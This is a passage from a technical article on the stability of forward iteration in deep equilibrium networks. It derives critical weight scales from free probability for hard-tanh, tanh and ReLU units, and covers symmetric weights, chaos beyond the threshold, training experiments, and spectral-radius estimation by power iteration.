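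One step is not enough to establish long-run growth, however, because the next step uses the same W and the same slopes. If the output of J tended to point in the directions that J stretches most, errors would keep growing faster than expected from r. The proof in Agarwala and Schoenholz rules this out with a property called R-diagonality. A matrix is R-diagonal if it is a product UP, where U is a uniformly random rotation and P is freely independent of U. Each application stretches the error by different amounts in different directions, then turns the result in a random direction. The stretched error therefore doesn't tend to point where the next stretch is greatest, so long-run growth depends on the average squared stretch instead of the largest one.

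Two large matrices are free, or freely independent, if the spectra of their sums and products are what one would get after rotating one of them at random. An orthogonal W gives the factorisation directly, with U = W/√V and P = √V diag(φ′(h*)). A Gaussian W has a singular value decomposition W = UΣQ, where U is a rotation independent of Σ and Q, so J = U·(ΣQ diag(φ′(h*))) has the required form if the slopes are free of W.

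By a theorem of Haagerup and Larsen, as stated in *On spectra and Brown's spectral measures of elements in free products*, the eigenvalues fill a ring centred on zero whose outer radius is the root-mean-square singular value of P. The average squared singular value of J is the sum of its squared entries divided by N. Each column of W has squared length close to V, so column j of J has squared length close to V·φ′(h*_j)², and the average is V·E[φ′(h)²]. If some units have slope zero, as with hard-tanh, the eigenvalues fill the whole disc.

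Like the circular law, this theorem allows a few eigenvalues outside the ring. *Support convergence in the single ring theorem* (2010) gives conditions under which there are none in the limit of infinite width.

Pennington and colleagues call the same quantity χ and use it to separate two phases of deep networks with untied weights. The average squared singular value of the Jacobian through L layers is χ^L, so gradients vanish if χ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. These networks and DEQs therefore become unstable at the same weight scale, although the criterion for untied networks uses the average squared singular value and the criterion for DEQs uses the largest eigenvalue magnitude.

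### The thresholds of the running example

For hard-tanh, the share of unsaturated units is the probability that a Gaussian number with variance q lies between −1 and 1:

p = erf(1/√(2q))

where erf is the error function. Setting r = √(Vp) to 1 gives V = 1/p. Substituting this into the variance equation and cancelling terms leaves one equation for q:

√(2q/π)·e^(−1/(2q)) = 1 − p + σ_x²

With σ_x = 1, the solution is q = 5.25, so the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 2.29 and 33.7% of the units are unsaturated. This gives V = 1/0.337 = 2.96 and a critical weight scale of √V = 1.72. These values satisfy the variance equation, since E[φ(h)²] = 0.772 and 2.96 × (0.772 + 1) = 5.25.

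The slope of tanh is sech²(h), so for tanh the spectral radius satisfies

r² = V·E[sech⁴(h)]

The average has no closed form but is easy to compute numerically. At the threshold, q is 11.41, E[tanh²(h)] is 0.772 and E[sech⁴(h)] is 0.155, which gives V = 6.44 and √V = 2.54. The mean square of the outputs matches that of the hard-tanh network to three decimals, but the weights are almost one and a half times as large.

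The predicted spectral radius rises slowly on the way to these thresholds:

| √V | Unsaturated units, hard-tanh | r, hard-tanh | r, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.32 | 1.08 |

Without saturation, r would equal √V. Saturation makes r smaller, but r still grows without bound as V increases. Once most units are saturated, E[φ(h)²] is close to 1 and q is close to V(1 + σ_x²). The standard deviation of h then grows in proportion to √V, so the share of units near zero, where the slope is large, falls only as 1/√V. Up to a constant, r² is V times that share, so r² grows in proportion to √V.

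The same reasoning explains most of the difference between the two activations. When the distribution of h is much wider than the region in which φ has a slope, its density is almost constant there, at 1/√(2πq). E[φ′(h)²] is then about A/√(2πq), where A is the area under the curve φ′(h)². Setting r = 1 gives

√V ≈ √(2π(1 + σ_x²))/A

For hard-tanh, the squared slope is 1 over an interval of length 2, so A = 2. For tanh, the squared slope is sech⁴(h), which integrates to A = 4/3. With σ_x = 1, the estimated thresholds are 1.77 for hard-tanh and 2.66 for tanh, each within 5% of the full calculation. Tanh remains stable at larger weights because its slope falls as soon as h moves away from zero, whereas hard-tanh transmits errors at full strength until it clips.

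The rule is also supported by a third activation, φ(h) = erf(√π·h/2), which Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) consider in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*. Its average squared slope is exactly 1/√(1 + πq). The area under the squared slope is √2, so the estimated threshold is 2.51. Solving the variance equation gives 2.40, which lies between the thresholds for tanh and hard-tanh, as the areas suggest.

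Near the threshold, r grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of √V, so a 1% error in r moves the predicted critical weight scale by about 2%.

### How the input raises the threshold

Without an input, the variance equation is q = V·E[φ(h)²]. Both activations satisfy |φ(h)| ≤ |h|, so E[φ(h)²] is at most q, and for V below 1 the only solution is q = 0. All units are then zero, r is √V, and both thresholds are √V = 1, as in the linear network.

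For V above 1, a second solution with q > 0 appears. In a wide network, this solution is always unstable, even though φ saturates. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of φ(h) is at most q·E[φ′(h)²], with equality only if φ is linear. Multiplying both sides by V/q turns the left side into 1 and the right side into r², so r exceeds 1 at every such solution. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* likewise reports that the nonzero rest states of its network are always unstable.

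A single tanh unit has the same threshold as the wide network, but above it nonzero fixed points replace zero as the stable state. *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis* (Lee, Choi and Kim, 2024) proves that tanh(az) has zero as its only fixed point for positive a up to 1 and three fixed points for a above 1, and that iteration from any positive start then converges to the positive one. In networks of finite width, the behavior just above the threshold depends on which eigenvalue crosses the unit circle. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* reports that two symmetric stable fixed points appear if the eigenvalue is real and positive. A crossing at −1 produces an orbit of period two, and a complex pair produces a longer cycle. *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes a damped tanh network of width 1,000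 in which a complex pair crossed first and the resulting cycle gave way to chaos as the weights grew.

An input adds Vσ_x² to the variance of the pre-activations without adding anything to the Jacobian directly. Its only effect on stability is to push units towards saturation, and this always helps. Solving the equations for inputs of different sizes gives these critical weight scales:

| Standard deviation of the input | Hard-tanh | Tanh |
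|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 4.18 |

A weak input raises the threshold much more for tanh than for hard-tanh. Expanding the equations for small σ_x gives a tanh threshold of about 1 + 0.91σ_x^(2/3), so even an input with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises it by about 4%. The same input changes the hard-tanh threshold by less than 0.1%, because almost no unit reaches the clipping points. For strong inputs, both thresholds grow in proportion to σ_x.

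We can check the table against published settings for ordinary tanh networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) initializes its networks exactly at χ = 1, with weight variance 2.025, bias variance 0.111 and q = 0.85. In a DEQ, this bias variance corresponds to an input with standard deviation √(0.111/2.025) = 0.23, and the critical weight scale is √2.025 = 1.42, which fits between the second and third rows of the table.

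The predicted threshold depends only on the mean square of the input, so inputs with the same norm have the same threshold, and inputs with a smaller norm have a lower one. A hard-tanh network with √V = 1.5 should converge on inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and fail on inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that converges in tests on normalised data could therefore diverge on weaker signals with the same weights.

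Neuroscientists and physicists call this effect the suppression of chaos by input. For an input that is constant in time, *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) takes r = 1 as the onset of chaos. Inputs that change over time also suppress chaos. In *Designing Chaotic Attractors* (2024), a driven tanh reservoir of 1,000 units following a periodic curve lost stability only when the spectral radius of its weights reached 1.25 to 1.30. Undriven reservoirs of this kind typically lose stability at 1.

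A network can supply such an input itself. In the recurrent networks of *Local connectivity balance shapes population dynamics in random recurrent networks* (2026), units with nonzero average activity send one another a constant signal unless each unit's incoming weights sum to zero. Balancing the weights removes this signal and raises the spectral radius.

### Symmetric weights

For symmetric weights the formula r² = V·E[φ′(h)²] fails, just as √V fails as the spectral radius of W itself. A symmetric W is not R-diagonal, since it stretches along its own eigenvectors and leaves the result pointing the same way. With hard-tanh, however, the block argument still works. The block of W that connects the unsaturated units is again a symmetric Gaussian matrix, with weight scale √(Vp), and the semicircle law doubles the radius:

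r = 2√(Vp)

Agarwala and Schoenholz derive this using free probability, and their derivation also covers slopes between 0 and 1. Let D be the diagonal matrix of slopes. Because the slopes are nonnegative, WD has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix D^(1/2)WD^(1/2), so its eigenvalues are real. The S-transform is a function computed from the moments of a spectrum, and the S-transform of a product of freely independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms. For hard-tanh at V = 1, the S-transforms are 1/√s for W and (1 + s)/(s + p) for D.

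Multiplying these and converting back gives a quadratic equation for the function M(λ) that generates the moments of the product:

λ²M = (M + p)²

Its discriminant is λ²(λ² − 4p), which is negative when λ lies between −2√p and 2√p. Eigenvalues lie where M is complex, so they fill this interval, except for a fraction 1 − p that are equal to zero. Restoring the weight scale multiplies the end points by √V. The published appendix misstates the S-transform of W in an intermediate line, but the error cancels before the final result. For tanh, the last steps must be done numerically.

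If the variance equation also held for symmetric weights, the running example with hard-tanh would have q = 0.36 and p = 0.90 at the threshold, and the critical weight scale would be 0.53, slightly above the linear network's 0.5. This value of q is probably too small, because the network is almost linear when 90% of its units are unsaturated, and in a linear network symmetric weights make the fixed point larger than the untied calculation gives. A larger q means more saturated units, so the true threshold is probably higher than 0.53.

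### ReLU networks

Unlike tanh and hard-tanh, ReLU never saturates on the positive side, so its threshold is the same for every input. Its slope is 1 for positive h and 0 for negative h. Since h is as likely to be positive as negative, half the units are active whatever the value of q. Therefore r² = V/2, and the threshold is V = 2, or √V ≈ 1.41. Making the input ten times larger makes the fixed point ten times larger but doesn't change the slopes.

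The variance of the pre-activations diverges at the same point. For ReLU, E[φ(h)²] is q/2, and with zero-mean input the variance equation has the solution

q = 2Vσ_x²/(2 − V)

With σ_x = 1, q is 2 at V = 1, 18 at V = 1.8 and 198 at V = 1.98, and it has no finite solution at V = 2. In the linear network, q diverges in the same way at V = 1, whereas in the tanh network it passes smoothly through 11.4 at the threshold. A positive input mean increases q and a negative one decreases it, but neither changes r² = V/2 or the resulting threshold.

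For this reason Pennington and colleagues find only one critical setting for deep ReLU networks, a weight variance of 2/N with no bias. This is He initialisation, the standard choice for ordinary ReLU networks. In a DEQ of the kind studied here, which receives its input at every step, He initialisation would put forward iteration exactly at the point where it is predicted to fail. Glorot initialisation, with V = 1, would give r = 0.71.

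A ReLU network without input needs separate treatment because its zero state lies on the kink of the activation function, where the Jacobian is undefined.

### What the derivation assumes

The most important assumption is that W is freely independent of the slopes φ′(h*). Taken literally, this looks false. The network finds h* by solving an equation that involves every weight, so the set of unsaturated units depends on W and is not a random sample.

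This may not matter for Gaussian weights, because the feedback between pairs of units nearly cancels, so each unit in a wide network receives almost the same signal as it would if it had no influence on the other units. For symmetric weights the feedback adds up, which makes the assumption doubtful.

*Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) proves this for networks with independent random weights. In the limit of infinite width, the weights are freely independent of any diagonal matrix obtained by applying a bounded function to the pre-activations, even if the network reuses the same weight matrix many times. The slopes of tanh and hard-tanh are bounded, so the theorem applies to h_t after any fixed number of steps t.

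It does not directly apply to h*, which takes infinitely many steps to reach. If the iteration converges quickly, h_t soon gets close enough to h* that the difference should not matter, but convergence becomes arbitrarily slow near the threshold. Agarwala and Schoenholz call the Gaussian limit of the nonlinear fixed point an open question. Gao, Liu and colleagues later proved such a limit for a closely related DEQ, but only for weight scales below 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, far from the thresholds calculated here.

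Experiments support the assumption for untrained layers. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied chi-squared tests to the diagonal entries of the slope matrix and found p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 across random seeds, as expected under independence. Adding a common random component to all the weights removed the independence. Training also creates correlations among weights, and Yang's theorem does not cover trained networks, so the thresholds are predictions for initialisation only.

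The remaining assumptions are milder:

- The pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero. This follows from the central limit theorem if no small group of weights dominates and the weights are nearly independent of the state. For orthogonal weights the variance equation needs less, because W multiplies every length by exactly √V, but evaluating the averages still requires the Gaussian shape.
- The input is independent of the weights. An input chosen to line up with particular directions of W could have a different threshold.
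- The width is infinite. At N = 1,000 the hard-tanh threshold depends on a block of only about 337 unsaturated units. If units saturated independently, their number would vary by about 15 from one network to another, which would change r by about 2% and the critical weight scale by about 4%. The largest eigenvalue of a Gaussian matrix also tends to lie slightly outside its disc, more so for a block of this size than for the full matrix. An excess of 3% in r would lower the threshold from 1.72 to about 1.62.
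- No unit lies exactly on a kink of hard-tanh. This is almost certain, but in the running example the nearest unit is typically only about 0.002 away from one, so the Jacobian describes the network exactly only for very small errors.

The variance equation does not require the iteration to converge. Above the threshold, q still gives the size of the pre-activations, but the r calculated from it exceeds 1, so the theory predicts no stable fixed point with those statistics.

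## How the predictions compare with observed divergence

Agarwala and Schoenholz tested the theory on random hard-tanh networks of width 1,000. They measured the variance of the pre-activations, the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian and the weight scale at which the residual stops vanishing. The predictions hold for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. For symmetric weights, the theory predicts failure at a smaller weight scale than observed.

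### Simulations at width 1,000

To test the variance prediction, Agarwala and Schoenholz ran forward iteration at a range of weight scales and compared the average squared pre-activation with the solution of the variance equation. Gaussian and orthogonal networks gave the same curve, which matched the prediction. The orthogonal match is weaker evidence than the Gaussian one because it hardly depends on the independence assumption. In symmetric networks, the measured variance was higher than predicted.

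The largest eigenvalue agreed with the theory in all three families when √V was small. For Gaussian and orthogonal weights, the agreement lasted until the eigenvalue came close to 1. Beyond 1, the measured values fluctuated widely, presumably because the iteration no longer ends at a fixed point and the Jacobian is evaluated at whatever state it reached last. The symmetric networks departed from the prediction earlier, at intermediate weight scales.

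The most direct test uses the residual after many steps, averaged over 1,000 samples. In every family, this residual rises from near zero as √V grows. For Gaussian and orthogonal weights, the rise occurs where the predicted spectral radius r reaches 1, which is at √V = 1.72 in the running example.

Agarwala and Schoenholz judge this agreement from plotted curves and give no numerical error. Such curves inevitably blur the threshold. At r = 0.97, each decimal digit of accuracy takes about 76 steps, so a network just below the threshold can still have a visible residual when the run ends. Individual networks also stop converging at slightly different scales, so averaging over many of them makes a sharp transition look gradual. The finite-width estimate of 1.62 for the running example is only 6% below the infinite-width value, so these curves may not distinguish the two.

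### The echo in symmetric networks

The theory assumes that the weights are independent of the fixed point. This assumption fails in a symmetric network because each unit's output feeds back to it through the units it connects to, and this effect does not shrink as the network gets wider. The same feedback between pairs of units doubles the spectral radius of W.

Clark calculates such returns for Gaussian weights by adding one neuron to a large network and tracing how it affects the other neurons and how they affect it in turn. The sum of these returns shrinks as 1/√N. In the running example at the hard-tanh threshold, the direct returns add up to roughly 0.05 times the unit's output, either positive or negative.

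The same echo occurs in spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms, or spins, interact with random strengths and signs. The simplest equation for the average magnetisation of each spin is m_i = tanh(β Σ_j J_ij m_j), where J is a symmetric random matrix and β is the inverse temperature. This equation overstates the field on spin i because the other spins are already partly aligned with it. The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations subtract this excess, called the Onsager reaction term. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) describes the correction as replacing each m_j with the value it would have without spin i's influence. Bolthausen's *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations* (2012) derives the term from the dependence of m_j on the shared weight g_ij = g_ji.

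Mulet, Pagnani and Parisi drop the reaction term from the TAP equations and solve the simpler equation by forward iteration from random starts in *Against Temperature Chaos in Naive TAP Equations*. Their system is therefore a symmetric tanh DEQ with no input and √V = β. Its zero state loses stability at √V = 1/2, while the full TAP equations have their transition at β = 1. More solutions appear as the weights grow. In one network of 16 units, zero was the only solution up to √V of about 0.59. A pair of opposite solutions then replaced it, and beyond about 2.5 there were a great many solutions.

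A DEQ does not subtract the echo, so the echo remains in its pre-activations. Agarwala and Schoenholz do not mention a reaction term. They attribute the mismatch to a loss of free independence and, as in the linear case, to the normality of symmetric matrices, which orthogonal matrices share. The explanation by echoes is thus an inference, but a related calculation supports it. Zenari, Taffarello and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits*, show that correlated reciprocal weights act on each unit like a connection to itself. They work in continuous time and without a constant input. Adapting their fixed-point equation to a fully symmetric DEQ gives

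h_i = η_i + s(φ(h_i) + x_i)

Here η_i is the Gaussian signal that unit i would receive if it had no influence on the others, and its variance is V·E[(φ(h) + x)²]. The strength of the echo, s, equals V times the average response of a unit's output to a small change in its input.

For hard-tanh, a saturated unit does not respond at all. An unsaturated one responds by 1/(1 − s), because its echo reinforces the push. If p is the fraction of unsaturated units, then s = Vp/(1 − s), or

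s(1 − s) = Vp

The left side reaches its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2, where r = 2√(Vp) equals 1. The stability formula for symmetric weights therefore still holds, but the echo changes the value of p in it. The echo reinforces what each unit is already doing, so more units saturate, and saturation stabilises the network.

The linear network provides a check on the echo equation, since all its units are unsaturated (p = 1). At V = 0.16, the echo equation gives an average squared output of 2.08, the same value as the earlier average over the semicircle. The uncorrected variance equation gives 1.19.

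With hard-tanh units and Gaussian input of unit variance, the predictions for symmetric weights change considerably:

| √V | r without the echo | r with the echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | just below 1 |

The corrected threshold is about 1.02, nearly twice the uncorrected 0.53, and only 24% of the units are unsaturated at that threshold. At √V = 0.53, the echo raises the predicted variance of the pre-activations from 0.37 to about 0.9. Both changes shift the predictions in the direction of the simulation results.

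The corrected r also approaches 1 gradually. At √V = 0.8, each decimal digit of accuracy already takes about 95 steps, and chance variation of a percent or two in the largest eigenvalue can decide whether a particular network converges. This would explain why Agarwala and Schoenholz saw more variation in the symmetric family's divergence.

An iteration that removes the echo offers further support. Bolthausen solves the full TAP equations with an iterative scheme that converges up to the de Almeida–Thouless line, the boundary of the spin-glass phase. *Emergence of near-TAP free energy functional in the SK model* (2023) states its convergence condition for spins in a constant external field h:

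β²·E[1/cosh⁴(β√q·Z + h)] ≤ 1

Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and q here is the average squared magnetisation. The slope of tanh is 1/cosh², so this condition has the same form as V·E[φ′(h)²] ≤ 1, the condition for tanh networks with Gaussian weights. The Gaussian condition therefore seems to apply to a symmetric matrix once the echo is removed.

### Cycles and chaos past the threshold

Past the threshold, a tanh or hard-tanh network keeps moving within its bounds. With symmetric weights, it can only alternate between two states. To see why, write y for z − x, so that y_{t+1} = φ(Wy_t + b) with b = Wx, and define

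E(y, y′) = G(y) + G(y′) − yᵀWy′ − bᵀ(y + y′)

where G is the convex function whose derivative is the inverse of φ. For a given y_t, the state that minimises E(·, y_t) is y_{t+1}. Symmetry of W makes E(y_{t−1}, y_t) equal to E(y_t, y_{t−1}), so moving on by one step amounts to replacing y_{t−1} by the minimiser y_{t+1}. Since the slope of φ never exceeds 1, this lowers E by at least half the squared distance between y_{t+1} and y_{t−1}. E cannot fall for ever, so that distance goes to zero, and the iteration approaches either a fixed point or a cycle of length two.

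*The importance of being empty* (2025) states the corresponding result for networks of binary units that all update at once. *Portfolio selection using neural networks* notes that symmetric Hopfield networks, a classic type of memory network, can end in a cycle of length two. The positive residual of a symmetric DEQ is therefore the distance between the two states in the cycle, and the iteration cannot be chaotic at any weight scale.

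Gaussian weights do lead to chaos. The standard reference is a 1988 paper by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, who studied a network in continuous time:

dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h)

They used tanh units, no input and weights of variance g²/N, so their coupling g is the weight scale √V. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) recount in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* that the zero state of an infinitely wide network is stable for g below 1, and that above 1 the only stable solution is chaotic. According to *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, fixed points still exist above 1 but are all unstable, and just above the transition their number grows roughly as e^((g−1)²N), which is about 22,000 at g = 1.1 and N = 1,000.

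The continuous-time network and forward iteration have the same fixed points, but a fixed point can be stable in one and not the other. It is stable in continuous time if every eigenvalue of J = W diag(φ′(h*)) has a real part below 1, while forward iteration requires absolute values below 1. For Gaussian weights, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on zero, which reaches both limits at the same radius, so the two thresholds agree. They differ for a random antisymmetric matrix, with W_ij = −W_ji, whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary and extend to 2√V in absolute value. The zero state is then stable in continuous time at every weight scale, but unstable under forward iteration once √V exceeds 1/2.

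Clark connects the two cases through the update h_{t+1} = (1 − δ)h_t + δWφ(h_t), which approximates continuous time when δ is very small and is forward iteration when δ = 1. Chaos means that a small difference between two runs grows exponentially, at an average rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent. For δ = 1, Clark cites a closed formula for this exponent by Molgedey and colleagues, ln(g√⟨φ′²⟩), which equals ln r when the average is taken over the moving states. The variance equation still holds when the state keeps moving, so the values of r calculated above the threshold give the average factor by which a small error grows per step. For the hard-tanh network with √V = 2, r is 1.08, and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to order one in about 500 steps.

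The same theory predicts the size of the residual. Let c be the covariance between a unit's pre-activations at two different steps. In a wide Gaussian network that has run for a long time, it satisfies

c = V(E[φ(h)φ(h′)] + σ_x²)

where h and h′ are Gaussian numbers with variance q and covariance c. One solution is always c = q, which means that the state has stopped changing. Near this solution, each step multiplies the gap q − c by r². The gap closes if r is below 1. If r is above 1, it opens until it reaches a second solution. In the running example with hard-tanh and √V = 2, the gap settles at about 2% of q. The state then has a length of about 85 and the residual is about 17, so most of the state stands still while a small part keeps changing. The equation is the same for every pair of different steps, so the changing part has no memory: it looks like fresh noise at each step.

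Input raises the threshold for chaos but makes errors grow faster once the threshold is passed. Without input, a tanh network 10% above its threshold amplifies errors by less than 1% per step. With unit-variance input, a network 10% above the higher threshold of 2.54 amplifies them by between 4% and 5%. Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015) report in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* that constant input also changes the critical coupling of a continuous-time network, except when the activation is threshold-linear, the neuroscientists' name for ReLU. The DEQ threshold for ReLU does not depend on the input either. Engelken and colleagues find that fluctuations in the input over time can greatly reduce both the dimension of the chaotic motion and the rate at which it amplifies uncertainty. Coarser time steps increase both.

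Infinitely wide networks pass directly from rest to chaos, while finite ones go through intermediate regimes. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* reports this for discrete-time networks with fixed random thresholds, which resemble a DEQ with a fixed input. Intermediate regimes also occur in continuous time. In one network of 1,000 units in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, the zero state lost stability at g = 1.006, but chaos began only at a somewhat larger g. Very small networks can also be chaotic. *Chaotic Dynamics in Iterated Map Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activation Function* studies one excitatory and one inhibitory unit, whose cycles double in length up to 32 steps before a 48-step cycle appears, with chaos at other settings. When the iterates of this pair enter the flat part of the activation, they settle into a strongly attracting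 cycle instead of chaos, because a flat activation erases small differences.

### Chaos before the spectral radius reaches 1

With tanh, chaos begins as the zero state becomes unstable, and it is weak at first. In continuous time the Lyapunov exponent is about (g − 1)²/2 just above the transition. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* shows that this gentle onset depends on the shape of the activation. The paper uses the family

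φ(h) = tanh(h) + ε·tanh³(h)

whose slope at zero is 1 for every ε. Whatever the value of ε, the zero state of a wide network is therefore stable up to g = 1. If ε is greater than 1/3, however, the slope has a local minimum at zero. At ε = 1 it rises to 1.33 near h = 0.66 before saturation brings it down. A weak signal then dies out at g = 0.9, while a stronger one reaches the steep part of the curve and can sustain itself.

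As a result, chaos and a stable zero state coexist over a range of couplings. At ε = 1, this range begins at g = 0.866 in an infinitely wide network, and the Lyapunov exponent is already positive when chaos first appears. In simulations that started at strong coupling and lowered it in small steps, activity persisted well below g = 1. In another simulation, a network of 4,000 units was running chaotically at g = 0.92 when the author rescaled its state, reducing the variance to about 23% of its previous value. The network returned to chaos with one rescaling factor and fell to zero with another that differed by 10⁻¹⁵.

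These results are for continuous time, but forward iteration should behave similarly. Without input, the variance of any persistent state satisfies q = V·E[φ(h)²]. The same equation gives the paper's nonzero rest states, and at ε = 1 its solutions first appear at g = 0.8655. By the Poincaré inequality, r is greater than 1 at all of them. A wide network with √V = 0.9 could therefore converge from a small starting state but behave chaotically from a large one, even though the Jacobian at zero has a spectral radius of only 0.9. According to the paper, Toyoizumi and Abbott had anticipated the abrupt onset in a discrete-time model in 2011.

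This is consistent with the local theorem, which guarantees convergence only from nearby states. The thresholds for tanh and hard-tanh in wide Gaussian networks still hold, because with an input their variance equation has only one solution, so there is no second, self-sustaining level of activity. For an activation whose slope initially increases as its input moves away from zero, checking the spectral radius at one fixed point is not enough to guarantee convergence from every starting state.

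### Training on MNIST and WikiText-103

Agarwala and Schoenholz also trained networks from different initialisations, first on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network had a residual DEQ layer with tanh, followed by a dense layer that produced ten scores. They compared Gaussian and orthogonal weights, tuned the learning rate for each weight family and scale, and trained each combination to convergence with ten random seeds.

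Orthogonal and Gaussian networks had similar test errors at small weight scales. At larger scales, orthogonal networks did better, and the mean error of the Gaussian networks rose above the median, which indicates that some seeds did much worse than the rest. The critical weight scale cannot explain this difference, since it is the same for both families. Stray eigenvalues and the more variable output length of Gaussian networks may explain it. The experiment does not test the calculated tanh threshold of 2.54, because its residual layer differs from the model used to calculate that threshold.

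The second task was language modelling on WikiText-103, with a DEQ built from a transformer layer. Here they included the symmetric family and again trained ten seeds at each scale. The average test perplexities, where lower is better, were:

| √V | Gaussian | Orthogonal | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 153.9 | 162.7 | 71.8 |
| 0.3 | 224.9 | 173.4 | 69.8 |
| 1.0 | 481.5 | 112.1 | 68.3 |

The order of the families reverses when they are ranked by their best individual runs. At √V = 1, the best Gaussian run reached a perplexity of 55.6, the lowest in the experiment, and the best orthogonal run reached 57.4. The best symmetric runs reached 68.1 and 66.1 at the two smaller scales. Training with Gaussian initialisation often fails, but it gives the best model when it succeeds.

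Average perplexity exaggerates the failures because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Nine runs at 56 and one at about 4,300 would produce the Gaussian average of 481.5. But the learning curves show that Gaussian runs very often failed to reach a low loss at √V = 1. At √V = 0.1, some Gaussian and orthogonal runs also failed to converge, while every symmetric run converged.

The results support the claim that the choice of matrix family affects training, but they do not confirm the calculated thresholds. Symmetric weights have the lowest threshold of the three families, with or without the echo, yet they trained most reliably. Failures at √V = 0.1 are also hard to attribute to the initial spectral radius of the dense layers, which should be far below 1 at that scale. The Jacobian can grow during training, and the attention layers also contribute to it.

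The set-up differs from the theory in other ways. Agarwala and Schoenholz solved for the fixed point with 20 steps of Broyden's method, which does not need a spectral radius below 1, so a failed training run is not evidence that forward iteration would have diverged. They varied only the dense layers, not the attention matrices. They also chose the learning rate and its schedule to perform well with Gaussian weights at √V = 0.1, although they report that other learning rates did not significantly improve performance in any family.

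The symmetric networks were also smaller. In the other two families, the dense block expanded the state from 700 to 2,800 dimensions and projected it back to 700. A symmetric matrix must be square, so the symmetric networks kept a width of 700 throughout and had a quarter as many weights in this block. Their smaller size alone could account for their higher best perplexity, and it may have contributed to their stability.

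## How the spectral radius grows in training and how it is limited

The critical weight scales calculated so far apply to random weights. Training tends to enlarge the Jacobian in equilibrium models, so a network that starts well below ρ = 1 can approach the point where forward iteration fails.

### Growth during training

Much of the early evidence comes from a 2021 paper by Bai and colleagues that lists the practical weaknesses of DEQs. As a DEQ trains, its solver needs more steps to reach the same residual, and by the end it can need more than three times as many. This happens even in Winston and Kolter's monotone networks, which always have a unique fixed point. These models used solvers other than forward iteration, so their step counts do not translate directly into values of ρ. With forward iteration, a threefold increase would mean that ρ had risen from, say, 0.7 to 0.89.

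Most implementations cap the number of solver steps, so growth in the spectral radius shows up as a larger residual when the solver stops. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the residuals of both the forward and the backward pass rose during training and levelled off at a high value. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) also rose.

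Language models trained on WikiText-103 sometimes broke down completely. The standard DEQ-Transformer ends each layer with layer normalization, which rescales the features at each position to a fixed mean and variance. It also uses weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately. Without weight normalization, the solver collapsed after about 18,000 training steps. When Bai and colleagues moved the layer normalization away from the end of the layer, the model diverged after about 25,000 steps. The standard model did not break down, but its residual also grew.

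Too low a cap on solver steps can destabilize training. With 16 steps per solve, ρ exploded early in the training of a DEQ-Transformer, and the perplexity exploded soon after. With 30 steps, the model trained normally. A plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which too few steps leave the state away from the fixed point, the gradient calculated there is wrong, and the resulting update makes the next solve harder.

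Silva also measured ρ around a collapse, in a network with two stacked equilibrium layers trained on MNIST. Validation accuracy fell from 89.9% to 14.2% in one epoch. Just before the fall, ρ was 0.67 in one layer and 0.63 in the other. By the end of the run, when accuracy had recovered to 53.1%, ρ was 1.15 and 1.89. Silva has no measurement from the moment of collapse, so the large ρ could be the cause of the collapse or a result of it. In another run, ρ started above 1 in both layers, fell below 1 within three epochs and later rose briefly above it several times, reaching 1.10 and 1.07 in the ninth epoch. Accuracy was still rising then and peaked at 92.3%.

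### Estimating the spectral radius of a trained network

The DEQ-Transformer's state has about 110,000 coordinates for each text sequence, so its Jacobian has about 12 billion entries. Computing all the eigenvalues of such a matrix is impractical. But automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by J or by its transpose without writing out the matrix, and power iteration needs nothing else. It starts from a random vector of length 1 and repeats two operations:

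1. Multiply the vector by J (or Jᵀ) and record the length of the result.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.

The part along the leading eigenvector comes to dominate, as it does for the error in forward iteration, so the recorded length approaches ρ. If the two largest eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, the rest of the vector shrinks tenfold relative to the leading part in about 20 multiplications.

The last recorded length fails as an estimate of the spectral radius when the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, because the vector keeps rotating. For example, the matrix [[0, −4.05], [0.2, 0]] has eigenvalues 0.9i and −0.9i, so its spectral radius is 0.9. Starting from (1, 0), the recorded lengths keep alternating between 0.2 and 4.05, neither of which is close to 0.9. Their geometric mean is exactly 0.9, so Buehlmaier's k-th-root estimate, the geometric mean of all the recorded lengths, solves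 the problem. Trained networks may have complex leading pairs, as large Gaussian matrices usually do, so the last recorded length is unreliable on its own.

If the inputs in a batch do not interact, the Jacobian of the whole batch has one block for each input, so power iteration on the combined vector finds the largest ρ in the batch. Estimating ρ for each input requires rescaling each input's part of the vector separately.

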